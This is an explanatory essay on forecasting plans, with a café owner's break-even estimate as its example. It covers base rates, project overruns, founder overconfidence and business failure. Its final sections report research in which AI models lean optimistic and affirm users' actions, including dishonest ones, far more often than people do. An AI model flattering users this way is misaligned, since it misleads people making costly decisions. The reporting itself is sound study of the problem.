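The most developed method for correcting forecasts with base rates comes from large public projects, as do the most famous misses. Buehler and colleagues mention the Sydney Opera House, which planners in 1957 expected to open in 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. A single case is little help in predicting the next project, so a forecaster needs to know how often projects overrun and by how much.

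Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, collected that information for transport. In 258 projects that he and his colleagues studied, railways cost 45% more than forecast on average and roads 20% more. He then turned Kahneman and Tversky's advice into a procedure, reference class forecasting, which has four steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the planned one, such as urban railways.
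2. For each of them, divide the final cost by the forecast cost, and put the results in order. A railway forecast at £100 million that cost £140 million has an overrun of 40%.
3. Decide what chance of going over budget is acceptable.
4. Find the overrun that only that share of past projects exceeded. This is the uplift, and the planner adds it to the new estimate.

In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI published guidance for the British Department for Transport on how much to add to project cost estimates. For railways, they recommended adding 40% if the sponsor accepts a 50% chance of going over budget, and 57% if the sponsor accepts only a 20% chance.

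Edinburgh's planned second tram line was an early case of applying these uplifts. The estimate before any allowance for risk was £255 million, and the promoters added about 25%, for a budget of roughly £320 million. The 40% uplift gives £357 million (255 × 1.40), and the 57% uplift gives about £400 million (255 × 1.57). The promoters' budget was below the £357 million figure, which half of past railways would have exceeded.

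Even £400 million looks low in hindsight. Edinburgh eventually opened a single line made from parts of the planned network, three years late, for £776 million. The route and the prices had changed, so this isn't a clean test of the forecast. But even with a budget set at a 20% risk of overrun, one project in five can be expected to exceed it, and the method doesn't estimate by how much.

An uplift increases each owner's own estimate based on how far other owners missed their forecasts, whereas the formula with r pulled the café's estimate towards the 18-month average for other cafés. An uplift suits plans that differ greatly in size, since a kiosk and a restaurant may both run 40% over. It works less well if some planners have already been cautious, because it adds the same 40% to their estimates as to overly optimistic ones.

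The third step is a choice about how much risk to accept, not a forecast. Data on past railways can't settle whether a city should accept a 50% risk or a 20% risk. That depends on what happens if the money runs out, which, for a café, the owner knows best. An assistant that gives the owner only the cautious figure has made that choice for them, probably without saying so.

### Tests of the method, and doubts about the overruns

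Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared reference class forecasting with other methods in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016). The other methods included Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates a plan thousands of times with randomly varied durations and costs, and earned value management, which projects the final result from progress so far. On data from real projects, reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time.

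That result is significant because simulation is the most careful form of the inside view. It allows for problems at every step of the plan, but only those the planner thought to enter, while past projects also include problems that nobody would have entered. The comparison still depended on good records of finished projects, which a first-time café owner rarely has.

Accuracy can also be a misleading test when planners control the work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a company that paid project leaders a bonus for accurate time forecasts. The next year the forecasts were much more accurate, but productivity fell because the leaders had raised their forecasts to figures they were almost certain to meet, then used up the spare time. A generous uplift to a building budget could be used up in the same way. This didn't happen in the computer exercise, which involved no spending. The students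 who applied their past record predicted later dates than the other two groups but took about as long to finish.

A more basic dispute is whether overruns reflect honest mistakes, since a railway's promoters may know that it will cost more than they say. Buehler and colleagues raised this possibility, and it is one reason they studied students, who had no funding to win. Flyvbjerg attributes overruns partly to optimism and partly to what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which planners understate costs and overstate benefits to get their projects approved.

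The cause of forecast errors may not matter much to a sponsor who only wants to know the likely cost, because the uplift is based on a record that includes both past promoters' exaggerations and their honest mistakes. The cause matters a good deal once promoters expect the uplift, because a dishonest promoter can lower the original estimate enough to cancel it.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018) that much of the apparent error in cost forecasts comes from changes in what gets built and from comparing final costs with very early estimates. If a city adds two stations to a planned railway, the railway costs more even though nobody misjudged the cost of the original plan. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that final costs should be compared with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, because that is when people rely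 on it.

Whether later additions count as a forecasting error depends on the question. A café owner who adds a pizza oven in month two has changed the plan, so it would be unfair to call the first budget a mistake. But if owners commonly add something, a lender would want to know. An assistant can ask whether the owner wants the cost of the café as planned or the total they will probably spend.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that people underestimate both the problems they will face and their ability to solve them, so underestimating the difficulty can lead them to take on worthwhile projects. Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein tested this idea on large projects and judged that it fitted 22% of them, according to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's summary. In the other 78%, underestimated difficulties went with benefits that fell short. One common shortfall was in the number of people who used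 the finished service, and a café's break-even depends on that number.

### An hour of training

Railway planners work from spreadsheets of past projects, but most forecasters have to find their own comparisons. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) provides some evidence that people can learn to do this quickly. It covers four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which volunteers estimated the probability of events in world politics, such as a leader leaving office by a certain date. Some volunteers first took a training module of less than an hour that taught them, among other things, to look for comparison classes and start from how often such events happen.

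Each year, the training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over the untrained group, as measured by the Brier score. The effect is modest, but the training took only an hour and the questions covered many subjects.

The study can't show how much of the gain came from base rates, because the module also taught people to search for better information, update their forecasts, average different estimates and review their past errors. Chang and colleagues left the question of which parts helped to future research. The forecasters also had no stake in the answers to questions such as whether a foreign president would resign. That put them in the position of the observers in the fifth student study, who readily used other people's records. Someone with a lease to sign does have a stake, as did the students doing the exercise.

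### Telling a model to start from base rates

An AI company could give its assistant the same advice in a sentence. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested whether that works. Two of the researchers, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, had worked on the tournament study. They gave four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 yes-or-no questions about events that none of the models could have seen in training. One version of the prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 others each added an instruction. The base-rate version told the model to consider "the historical frequency of similar events" before the details, then adjust for the particular case.

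In this study, the Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227 across all the prompts, which is only slightly better.

The base-rate instruction improved the score by 0.011, or about 5%. A related instruction, to imagine 100 similar cases and count how many would turn out "yes", improved it by 0.014. These were two of the largest gains in the study, but neither was statistically significant in the main analysis, which accounted for the tendency of forecasts on the same question to be right or wrong together. Both were significant in a simpler analysis that ignored this tendency. In a second round, which included two early reasoning models, the researchers combined the more promising instructions. Base rates plus step-by-step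 reasoning gave no gain in the main analysis, and no combination improved the score reliably.

Some instructions made the forecasts worse, including telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning. That worsened the score by 0.030, more than twice the improvement from the base-rate instruction. The forecasts moved from an average of 13 percentage points away from 50% to about 20, but they weren't accurate enough to justify the added confidence. Bayes' rule is correct, but it requires estimates, such as how much more common a signed hospital contract is among cafés that succeed than among those that fail, and the models may well have made those up.

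This is weak support for a base-rate default, at least if the default is just a line in the assistant's instructions. The instruction gave the models no data about similar events, so they had to recall or guess the frequency, and the better ones may already have been doing so without being told to. A planner who looks up 258 finished projects works from recorded outcomes rather than a recollection of whether such projects usually run late.

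Models have also improved a lot since then. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting systems with professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of the ten best systems trailed a team of ten professionals by 0.26 points per question, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places on the combined leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the best AI systems also roughly match superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own test.

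Such systems would presumably forecast a café's prospects better than GPT-4o would, but it's hard to say by how much. *The copier line*, an analysis of the institute's test, points out that forecasters there could see a market price, which already combines many people's opinions. Of 527 forecasters, human and AI, 442 scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. No such market exists for a small café, so a system would have to forecast its prospects without a price to start from.

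News can also improve forecasts. In Forecast-Dojo, the replayed prediction-market test described earlier, Ye and colleagues had each model forecast the same event on several dates. When the models could search the news, their average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. (Most of these questions had more than two possible outcomes, so the scores aren't comparable with the ones above.) Without search, the scores stayed flat. The gains came mostly on dates when the models found more new evidence.

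An assistant's first forecast for a café will rely heavily on how other cafés have performed because it has little other evidence. The best way to improve the forecast is probably to ask the owner to come back with the first month's sales.

### How much of this applies to a café

None of these studies tested a personal plan like the café. The students were mainly forecasting their own effort, and most had done similar work many times. In the computer exercise, the base rate was each student's own history. The café owner has no history with cafés and would have to use other people's, which Buehler and colleagues call a population base rate. The owner should be less reluctant to accept this kind of base rate, because there are no old failures to explain away, but can also more easily say that those people were different.

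The owner's past projects may still be useful. Someone who has renovated two kitchens, each of which took twice as long as planned, has learned something about their own estimates that they couldn't get from a survey of cafés. This history is more relevant to the building work than to the number of customers. An assistant could ask about it and then, as the third group did, double the planned time to get an opening date and work out what would have to happen for the café to open that late.

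A café owner who writes a business plan for a bank has the railway promoter's motive on a smaller scale, because a six-month forecast is more likely to get the loan than a fourteen-month one. An assistant can't tell from the spreadsheet whether "six months" is a sincere hope or a figure chosen to win the loan, but it can ask whether the owner would use the same figure to decide how much of their own money to keep back.

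For smaller jobs, the evidence doesn't support correcting people by default. If the owner says the menu will be ready by Friday, an assistant has no basis in the research for assuming that the estimate is too low, and outsiders can easily overcorrect, as the observers in the fifth student study did. The case for adjusting an estimate is stronger when the work is larger and depends on more people, and when the user has already decided to go ahead.

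The sources support different adjustments to the café's six-month estimate, and none has data on cafés. The 20% median overrun for larger software projects would turn six months into a little over seven, and the 64% overrun from the theses would turn it into almost ten. The invented 18-month average gave 14.4 months. An assistant that called any of these the base rate for the café would be claiming more than the evidence supports.

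The owner's decision depends less on which class of projects the café belongs to than this spread suggests. In the earlier example, the owner's reserve covered about six months and three weeks of losses, so any overrun above 11% would use it up. All of those figures are above 11%, so whichever one applies, the owner needs a larger reserve, a cheaper site or a way to lose less each month. An assistant can show the owner this calculation without first settling on a class.

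## How overconfident founders are and what failure rates mean

The café owner's reserve is too small to cover a large misjudgment, so it matters a lot how well people judge their chances when they start a business. The findings on students and railway planners are only a rough guide to that. Researchers have also asked business owners directly, and most expected to do well.

### Eight chances in ten

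Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs’ Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 American members of the National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business association, who had recently become business owners. About 64% had started their business, 30% had bought it, and nearly half were in retail. The researchers asked, "What are the odds of your business succeeding?" and offered eleven answers, from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10. They asked the same about "any business like yours".

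On average, the owners gave their own business 8.1 chances in 10 of succeeding and similar businesses 5.9. A third of them gave their own business 10 out of 10. Of all the owners, 68% thought their chances were better than those of similar businesses, 27% thought they were the same, and 5% thought they were worse. Cooper and colleagues had expected an average of 5 at most, because earlier studies suggested that at least half of new businesses closed or changed hands within five years.

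The researchers also checked whether better-prepared owners were more confident. Nine characteristics that earlier research had linked to success, such as education, starting capital and having owned a business before, together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds of success that owners gave themselves. The earlier research was patchy, so some of the nine may not matter much. Still, an assistant learns very little about how well prepared an owner is from hearing "I know this will work".

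These owners had already committed themselves when they answered, and half had been in business for a year or more. People tend to talk up a choice once they have made it, so the owners might have given lower odds before signing a lease, which is when the café owner is asking for help. Cooper and colleagues also left "succeeding" undefined, so one owner may have meant staying open and another making a good living.

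The owners risked nothing by giving optimistic answers to a survey. Half had invested at least $20,000 and half worked 60 hours a week or more, which suggests their optimism was sincere. But people may work such long hours out of worry as well as confidence.

In 2010, Gavin Cassar, an accounting researcher, compared the expectations of Americans who were trying to start a business with what later happened. They overestimated their chances of getting the business running, and those who succeeded had overestimated its sales and number of employees. Founders who had prepared financial projections made more overoptimistic sales forecasts. Perhaps people who expect high sales are keener to write projections, but filling in a spreadsheet may also make founders believe its numbers more. If so, an assistant that helps with the café's spreadsheet could be making the owner's forecast worse.

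Lu and colleagues worry that generative AI may increase both founders' belief in their own abilities and their overconfidence.

### How 60% of drivers can be above average

That 68% thought they were better than their peers doesn't prove that many of them were wrong, as the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed in *Overconfidence?* (2007). They imagine a large population of new drivers, a third of them low-skilled, a third medium and a third high. In any one period, a low-skilled driver has an 80% chance of causing an accident, a medium one 40% and a high one zero. At first, nobody knows their own skill.

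Among 300 of these drivers, all 100 with high skill have a clean record after one period, as do 60 with medium skill and 20 with low skill. So 180 drivers, or 60%, have had no accident. Each of them can work out that their chance of being in the top third is 100 in 180, or about 56%. So 60% of drivers rate themselves above average, and all of them are reasoning correctly from what they know.

The published version of Benoît and Dubra's paper, *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), concludes only that better-than-average ratings alone can't demonstrate overconfidence. Benoît and Dubra don't claim that people are free of it.

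The business owners resemble the drivers with clean records, because most had stayed open for several months while some similar businesses had presumably closed. Suppose 59% of businesses like theirs succeed, as the owners estimated, and 20% close in the first year. A business that survives the year then has a 59 in 80 chance of succeeding, or about 74%, which accounts for most of the gap between 59% and 81%. A first-year closure rate of 27% would account for the whole gap.

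But Cooper and colleagues found that owners who had only just started were as optimistic as those who had been open for 16 months or more. If surviving had made the owners confident, those who had been open longest should have been the most confident.

A better test is to compare the chances people state with how often they succeed. When people reason as the drivers do, some estimates are too high and others too low, but the average across a large group matches the actual success rate. The students in the planning-fallacy experiments missed their own forecasts far more often than they expected to, so their errors didn't average out.

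Benoît and Dubra also point out how much a single figure can leave out. In their example, a woman who is unsure of her reaction time could reasonably place herself in the sixth, seventh or eighth tenth of the population, depending on whether she uses her average estimate, the middle of her range or the most likely value.

The café owner's "six months" has the same ambiguity. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 40% chance of breaking even in month 6, 30% in month 9 and 30% in month 18. The most likely month is 6, the median is 9, and the average is 10.5. An owner who says "six months" may therefore have a fairly realistic view of the risks and just be naming the most likely month. Before correcting the figure, an assistant could ask, "Is that your best case, your most likely case, or a date you'd bet on?"

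### Three kinds of overconfidence

The word "overconfidence" covers several different mistakes. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three of them:

| Kind | What the café owner might believe | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | "We'll break even in 6 months" | It takes 14 |
| Overplacement | "I'll do better than most new café owners" | The café does about as well as the others |
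| Overprecision | "It'll be 5 to 7 months, I'm almost certain" | The range is far too narrow for what the owner knows |

People who make one of these mistakes don't necessarily make the others. Moore and Healy had 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, some easy and some very hard. They paid the students for good scores and for accurate guesses about how they and another participant had done, so the students had more financial reason to guess accurately than the business owners did.

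On the hard quizzes, the students scored 0.7 on average but thought they had scored 1.5. On the easy ones, they scored 8.9 and thought they had scored 8.6. Yet they thought they had done worse than others on the hard quizzes and better than others on the easy ones, by more than the real differences justified.

Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. People know only roughly how they did and even less about how others did, so they pull both estimates towards what they expected beforehand. A student who expected to score 5 and scored 9 might guess 8 for themselves and 7 for others. If they scored 1, they might guess 2 and 3. This reasoning resembles Kahneman and Tversky's correction for weak evidence.

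This account doesn't fit the business owners neatly. Running a business is hard, so by this account, owners should have overestimated their own chances but rated other people's even higher. Instead they rated their own chances well above other people's. Perhaps running a business looks easy to people who haven't done it for long, especially if they have been customers of that kind of business for years. In market-entry experiments, people crowd into contests that look easy and avoid ones that look hard. Most people can imagine running a café because they have sat in so many, but they can't easily imagine running a chip factory.

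Overprecision is the most persistent of the three. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the range contains it less than half the time. An assistant could address this by asking the owner for the earliest and latest plausible dates, then asking what would have to happen for the café to miss both. Replacing the owner's 6 months with 14 doesn't correct the mistake, because 14 is also a single estimate with no range.

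### Paying to compete

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo used real money to test whether overconfidence leads people into markets that are too crowded. Players decided independently whether to enter a market with room for only a few. The top-ranked entrants shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If a market had room for four and nine people entered, the four winners would share $50 and the five losers would lose $50 in total, so the entrants as a group would make nothing.

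The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and, in others, on skill, such as how well the players answered trivia questions. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill, and the entrants earned less as a result. The increase in entry was largest in groups of people who had volunteered knowing that skill would count.

Those volunteers seem to have forgotten that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. The players also forecast how many people would enter, so underestimating the number of entrants doesn't explain the result. Many entered expecting to make money themselves, even though they expected the entrants as a group to lose money.

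Someone who makes better coffee than anyone they know could easily make the same mistake, because many of their competitors are also the best coffee makers in their own circles. AI assistants may add to the crowding by giving different founders similar ideas. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of 291,314 launches on Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. The share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16% after ChatGPT came out. An owner who got their café concept from an assistant should check whether anyone nearby has a similar one.

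Grieco and Hogarth explain excess entry differently, arguing that people like uncertain gambles on things they feel competent at. Their experiment supported this, and overconfidence played no part in it. A café owner might prefer a 30% chance that depends on their coffee to a 30% chance in a lottery. If so, hearing that the chance is 30% gives them no reason to change their mind, because they already believed that.

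Benoît and Dubra add that a choice reveals only part of what someone believes, so researchers can misread actions just as they can misread questionnaires. Later experiments designed to address this criticism found overconfidence that rational updating couldn't explain, at least for people who care only about money.

Founders as a group probably overrate their chances, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. The best-known measure is the 22-point gap in the 1985 survey. Part of that gap may come from sampling businesses that had survived, so it would be a mistake to subtract 22 points from the café owner's estimate.

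### What it means when a business closes

Even an accurate forecast of failure depends on what counts as failure. The usual measure is closure, because it appears in official records. But owners also close businesses because they retire, take a better job, or finish the one contract the business existed for.

In 1996, the US Census Bureau surveyed people whose business had closed and asked whether the business was successful or unsuccessful when they decided to stop. Among owners of businesses that opened between 1989 and 1992 and closed between 1992 and 1996, 29% answered "successful".

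In the same period, about half of new American businesses with employees closed within four years. If their owners considered 29% of those closures successes, a little over a third of the businesses failed. This is approximate because most businesses in the Census survey had no employees, but the share of successes was similar, at 27%, among the closed businesses that did.

The figure varied a lot between groups. Only 13.5% of owners of closed retail businesses called them successful, and official statistics at the time counted restaurants as retail. Among owners of closed businesses that had started with $50,000 or more, the share was almost 38%. A café started with $60,000 belongs to both groups, so the reference class problem applies here too.

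Some of these owners may have judged their businesses too generously in hindsight. *Death is not a success*, an article in the *International Small Business Journal*, criticises researchers for repackaging failures as successes and maintains that most business exits are unsuccessful. The Census answers are consistent with that claim, since about seven in ten owners said their closed business hadn't succeeded, but they don't support treating every closure as a failure. An assistant quoting survival statistics should say that half of the businesses "had closed", and use "failed" only if the source measured failure.

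The reverse mistake is to assume that a business is doing well because it is still open. A café can stay open for years while its owner earns less than the baristas.

### Lower pay, and a way back

*Does entrepreneurship pay?* (Hamilton, 2000) found that most self-employed Americans started out earning less than they would have as employees, and their earnings grew more slowly. After ten years in business, the median gap was 35%. If the café owner's old job would have paid $60,000 by then, a 35% gap would put the owner's earnings at $39,000.

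Hamilton found that the earnings gap wasn't caused by less able employees going into business for themselves. He concluded that self-employment has substantial benefits other than money. Overconfidence might explain why people start a business, but it is a weaker explanation for why they stay, since after ten years an owner knows what the business pays. Some owners may keep expecting next year to be better. Others presumably like working for themselves enough to accept the lower income, and an assistant that compared only incomes would miss most of what they care about.

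Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, argued that earlier estimates of entrepreneurs' earnings were biased because they ignored the value of being able to try an idea and stop. Someone whose business isn't working can return to a job after a year or two of low income, while someone whose business does well can keep it for decades. Measuring everyone's earnings at one moment doesn't capture this choice between stopping and continuing.

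Manso followed people over their careers using a long-running American survey, which began with 12,686 people aged between 15 and 22, according to Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur’s Livelihood If Failing in Business?*. Fortune (2016) reports that he analysed the earnings of more than 5,000 people between 1979 and 2012. Most of those who tried self-employment went back to a salaried job within two years, and their pay didn't suffer. Those who had lasted longer than two years went on to earn 10% to 20% more. InvestmentNews' *Who is wealthier — entrepreneurs or salaried workers?* reports that entrepreneurs earned more on average over a lifetime than salaried workers, with only slightly more variation.

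These results make trying a business look much safer than closure rates do. But Manso's data didn't distinguish corner shops from technology companies, so the averages may not describe cafés. People who last longer than two years may also have been more capable already, so the business may not have caused their higher pay.

Other research, however, finds that former entrepreneurs who return to paid work earn less in the short term than colleagues who never left, and that employers are responsible for part of the gap. Founders may also take longer to return than Manso's figures suggest. In another long-running American survey, almost half of the people who went into business for themselves were back in paid work within five years.

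A more basic problem for the café owner is that wages don't reflect lost savings. A freelance designer who gives up after a year may have lost little more than a year's salary, while a café owner may return to the same job at the same pay but with $60,000 less in the bank and several years left on the lease. An assistant could reasonably spend less time on the owner's chance of success and more on whether the landlord would accept a break clause, which lets a tenant leave early.

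### When a 20% chance is worth taking

A low chance of success doesn't by itself make a plan a bad one. Suppose a venture has a 20% chance of gaining $500,000 and an 80% chance of losing $60,000. (These figures are invented, and the venture is more ambitious than the café.) The average result, or expected value, is each outcome multiplied by its chance:

0.2 × $500,000 − 0.8 × $60,000 = $100,000 − $48,000 = +$52,000

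A type of business can lose money for four out of five people who start one and still produce a gain on average. Venture capital investors, who fund young companies in return for a share of them, rely on this pattern. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that these investors make their returns on the one investment out of many that is a huge success. Most of the others return less than they cost.

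The founder's overconfidence may not matter here either. The venture has a positive average return as long as its chance of success is above about 11%. A founder who believes the chance is 40% when it is really 20% is badly wrong but, judging by the average return, would make the same decision with the correct figure.

Now suppose that the first $10,000 of the $60,000 pays for a trial, and that the trial exposes half of the ventures that would fail. Those founders stop and lose only $10,000. Out of 100 ventures, 20 succeed, 40 stop after the trial and 40 pass the trial but fail later:

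0.2 × $500,000 − 0.4 × $10,000 − 0.4 × $60,000 = $100,000 − $4,000 − $24,000 = +$72,000

The trial adds $20,000 to the average without making any venture more likely to succeed. Of the 100 ventures, 60 pass the trial and 20 of those succeed, so founders who pass now have a one in three chance. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2016) describe how investors learn whether a venture is viable through a series of investments. They argue that this is particularly valuable in entrepreneurship, where most ventures fail completely and a few do extremely well.

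The example assumes that the trial never stops a venture that would have succeeded, but real trials do, for instance when bad weather hurts a coffee stall's sales. Each such mistake costs $510,000: the $500,000 gain plus the $10,000 already spent. The trial would do more harm than good if it stopped more than about one in five of the ventures that would have succeeded.

A single café also has a much smaller upside. If success were worth $100,000 to the owner instead of $500,000, the average result would be a loss of $28,000, or $8,000 with the trial. For a plan like this, a 20% chance of success is a strong financial argument against going ahead. Even if most great companies looked like long shots, an assistant shouldn't treat that as a reason to open a small café.

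Even the original venture, with its average gain of $52,000, is a poor bet for someone who can't afford to lose. A founder with one venture has an 80% chance of losing the money, and none of the possible outcomes is the average gain. An investor who backs ten independent ventures like it has about an 11% chance that all ten will fail.

Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. Under that assumption, the venture without the trial is about as good as a certain gain of $32,000 for someone who has $1 million. For someone who has $70,000, it is as good as being left with $22,000 for certain, so they should keep their money. The trial raises that figure to $46,000, which is still less than the $70,000 they have. Even if the venture passed the trial, they would do better to stop and keep the remaining $60,000, unless the result had raised the chance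 of success above about 44%.

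## How AI advisors judge plans and how users respond

Calculations like these need an estimate of the chance of success, and a café owner who doesn't have one may ask an AI assistant. The answer won't help much if it is as optimistic as the owner's own guess. Researchers have tried to measure whether AI models tend to predict good outcomes, how often they side with the people who consult them, and what those people do afterwards.

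### Asking about success and failure separately

Nobody knows the true chance that a particular café will succeed, so it is hard to show that a model has overestimated it. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, worked around this by asking each model two separate questions about the same situation: how likely is the good outcome, and how likely is the bad one? One or the other must happen, so the two answers should add up to 100. The score shows how far they depart from that:

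score = chance of success − (100 − chance of failure)

In one scenario, a student has attended most classes before a final exam, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 20% chance of not passing, which implies an 80% chance of passing. Cho and Koshiyama subtract the implied chance from the stated one, so the score is 72 − 80 = −8. They call a negative score pessimistic and a positive one optimistic.

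They gave 60 of these scenarios to 16 models from eight companies. In one, a clothing shop considers selling online, and in another, someone has kept up an exercise routine for two weeks. Fourteen models had positive average scores, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small Chinese model. GPT-5.4 averaged +10, despite its answer about the exam. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages, while Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 averaged +6.1. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

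The score measures consistency, not accuracy. A model that gave the café an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure would score a perfect zero. If only 30% of such cafés succeeded, its 80% estimate would still be far too high.

### A total over 100 isn't always optimism

The label "optimistic" is also questionable. The score equals the sum of the two answers minus 100, so a higher estimated chance of failure raises it as much as a higher estimated chance of success. A model that gave the café a 50% chance of success and a 65% chance of failure would score +15 and count as optimistic, despite giving failure the higher probability.

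Cho and Koshiyama notice this in GPT-5.4-mini, which gave high figures for both outcomes. They also report average answers for six models from a smaller run, which makes it possible to check the others. The last column of the table rescales each model's two answers to add up to 100.

| Model | Average chance of good outcome | Average chance of bad outcome | Score | Good outcome after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
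| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47% |

After rescaling, the models hardly differ. Haiku and Sonnet both put the good outcome at 47%, even though Haiku is classed as optimistic and Sonnet as pessimistic. They differ in that Haiku gives a higher figure to whichever outcome the question names.

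That could still mislead a café owner. On these averages, GPT-5.4 would give an owner who asked about success a 54% chance of succeeding. If the owner asked about failure instead, it would give a 55.5% chance of failing, which implies only a 44.5% chance of success. A hopeful owner is more likely to ask about success, so the inconsistency makes the plan look more promising. An assistant could correct for this by privately answering both questions before it replies.

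### What moves the estimate

For 15 control questions, the scenario supplied the probability or enough information to calculate it. One described a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model gave the stated figure and showed no lean. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the distortion appears only when models have to estimate a probability themselves.

This result offers some support for having assistants look up a base rate first, but the test was easy. Other control questions involved dice and playing cards, where the right answer follows directly from the question. A café forecast also requires adjusting the average for the details of the plan.

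Warning a model about optimism helped less than giving it a figure. The researchers told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which by their count removed about a third of its optimistic bias. They tested the warning only on this model.

A single added sentence had a much larger effect. Favourable sentences, such as one giving a founder ten years of industry experience, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and unfavourable ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The total difference was about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet. Ten years of experience may well justify a large adjustment, but another favourable sentence added only that the student now had a clearer sense of the exam format. A café owner chooses which facts to give the assistant, so mentioning a year as a barista and leaving out an overdraft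 could raise the forecast by more than any warning would lower it.

Models also adjust their estimates unreliably. In another test, the evidence in a scenario grew stronger in steps, so the estimates should have kept moving in the same direction. The five models tested in English moved their estimates the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases. An assistant that starts from the right average for cafés could therefore make its forecast worse when it accounts for the lease and the menu.

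Flattery doesn't seem to explain the lean. Changing "a person" to "you" or "a close friend" altered the scores by less than two points in the two models tested. But the instructions described the models as outside observers in a study of probability estimates, which is very different from a conversation with an owner who has just written three excited paragraphs about a café.

Training also affects the lean, so developers can change it, whether or not they intend to. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training raised the scores of all four of Meta's Llama models they tested by 15 to 41 points and lowered those of all five of Alibaba's Qwen models by 6 to 16.

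The chance of success a model gives a plan may not predict how strongly it recommends the plan. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, the researchers asked how strongly each model would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. For six of the seven, the two ratings added up to well below 100. The researchers describe this as caution, but a model that weakly recommends both options would also get a low total. Even so, the same assistant could give a café a generous chance of success and still hesitate to recommend opening it.

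### How often assistants take the user's side

Agreeable assistants became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT too flattering. Researchers have since measured milder forms of the problem in many models.

The most widely quoted figure comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which found that 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figure is a difference in percentage points, so if people approve of 39 actions in 100, the models approve of 88. A reader who took it as a ratio would calculate only 58.

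On general questions about personal matters, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models did so about 87% of the time on average, 48 percentage points more. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human figure. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by design. The models affirmed the poster's behavior in 51% of these posts.

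According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the 49% figure covers both sets of questions. It can't be a relative increase, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. It is apparently the average of the 48-point and 51-point gaps.

The 87% counts only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, and the median model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 general questions. Endorsing a sensible plan also isn't sycophantic, and the people in the comparison may sometimes have been too harsh. But the models also endorsed 47% of a third set of statements, which described harmful or dishonest acts such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and that approval is harder to defend.

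Users may not notice when an assistant is being too agreeable. Stanford University reports that participants in the study rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies as equally objective. The sycophantic replies rarely said outright that the user was right. When one user asked about pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed for two years, the reply called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship. A café owner might similarly read that "a six-month target reflects a strong focus on early profitability", which sounds like analysis but doesn't address whether six months is likely.

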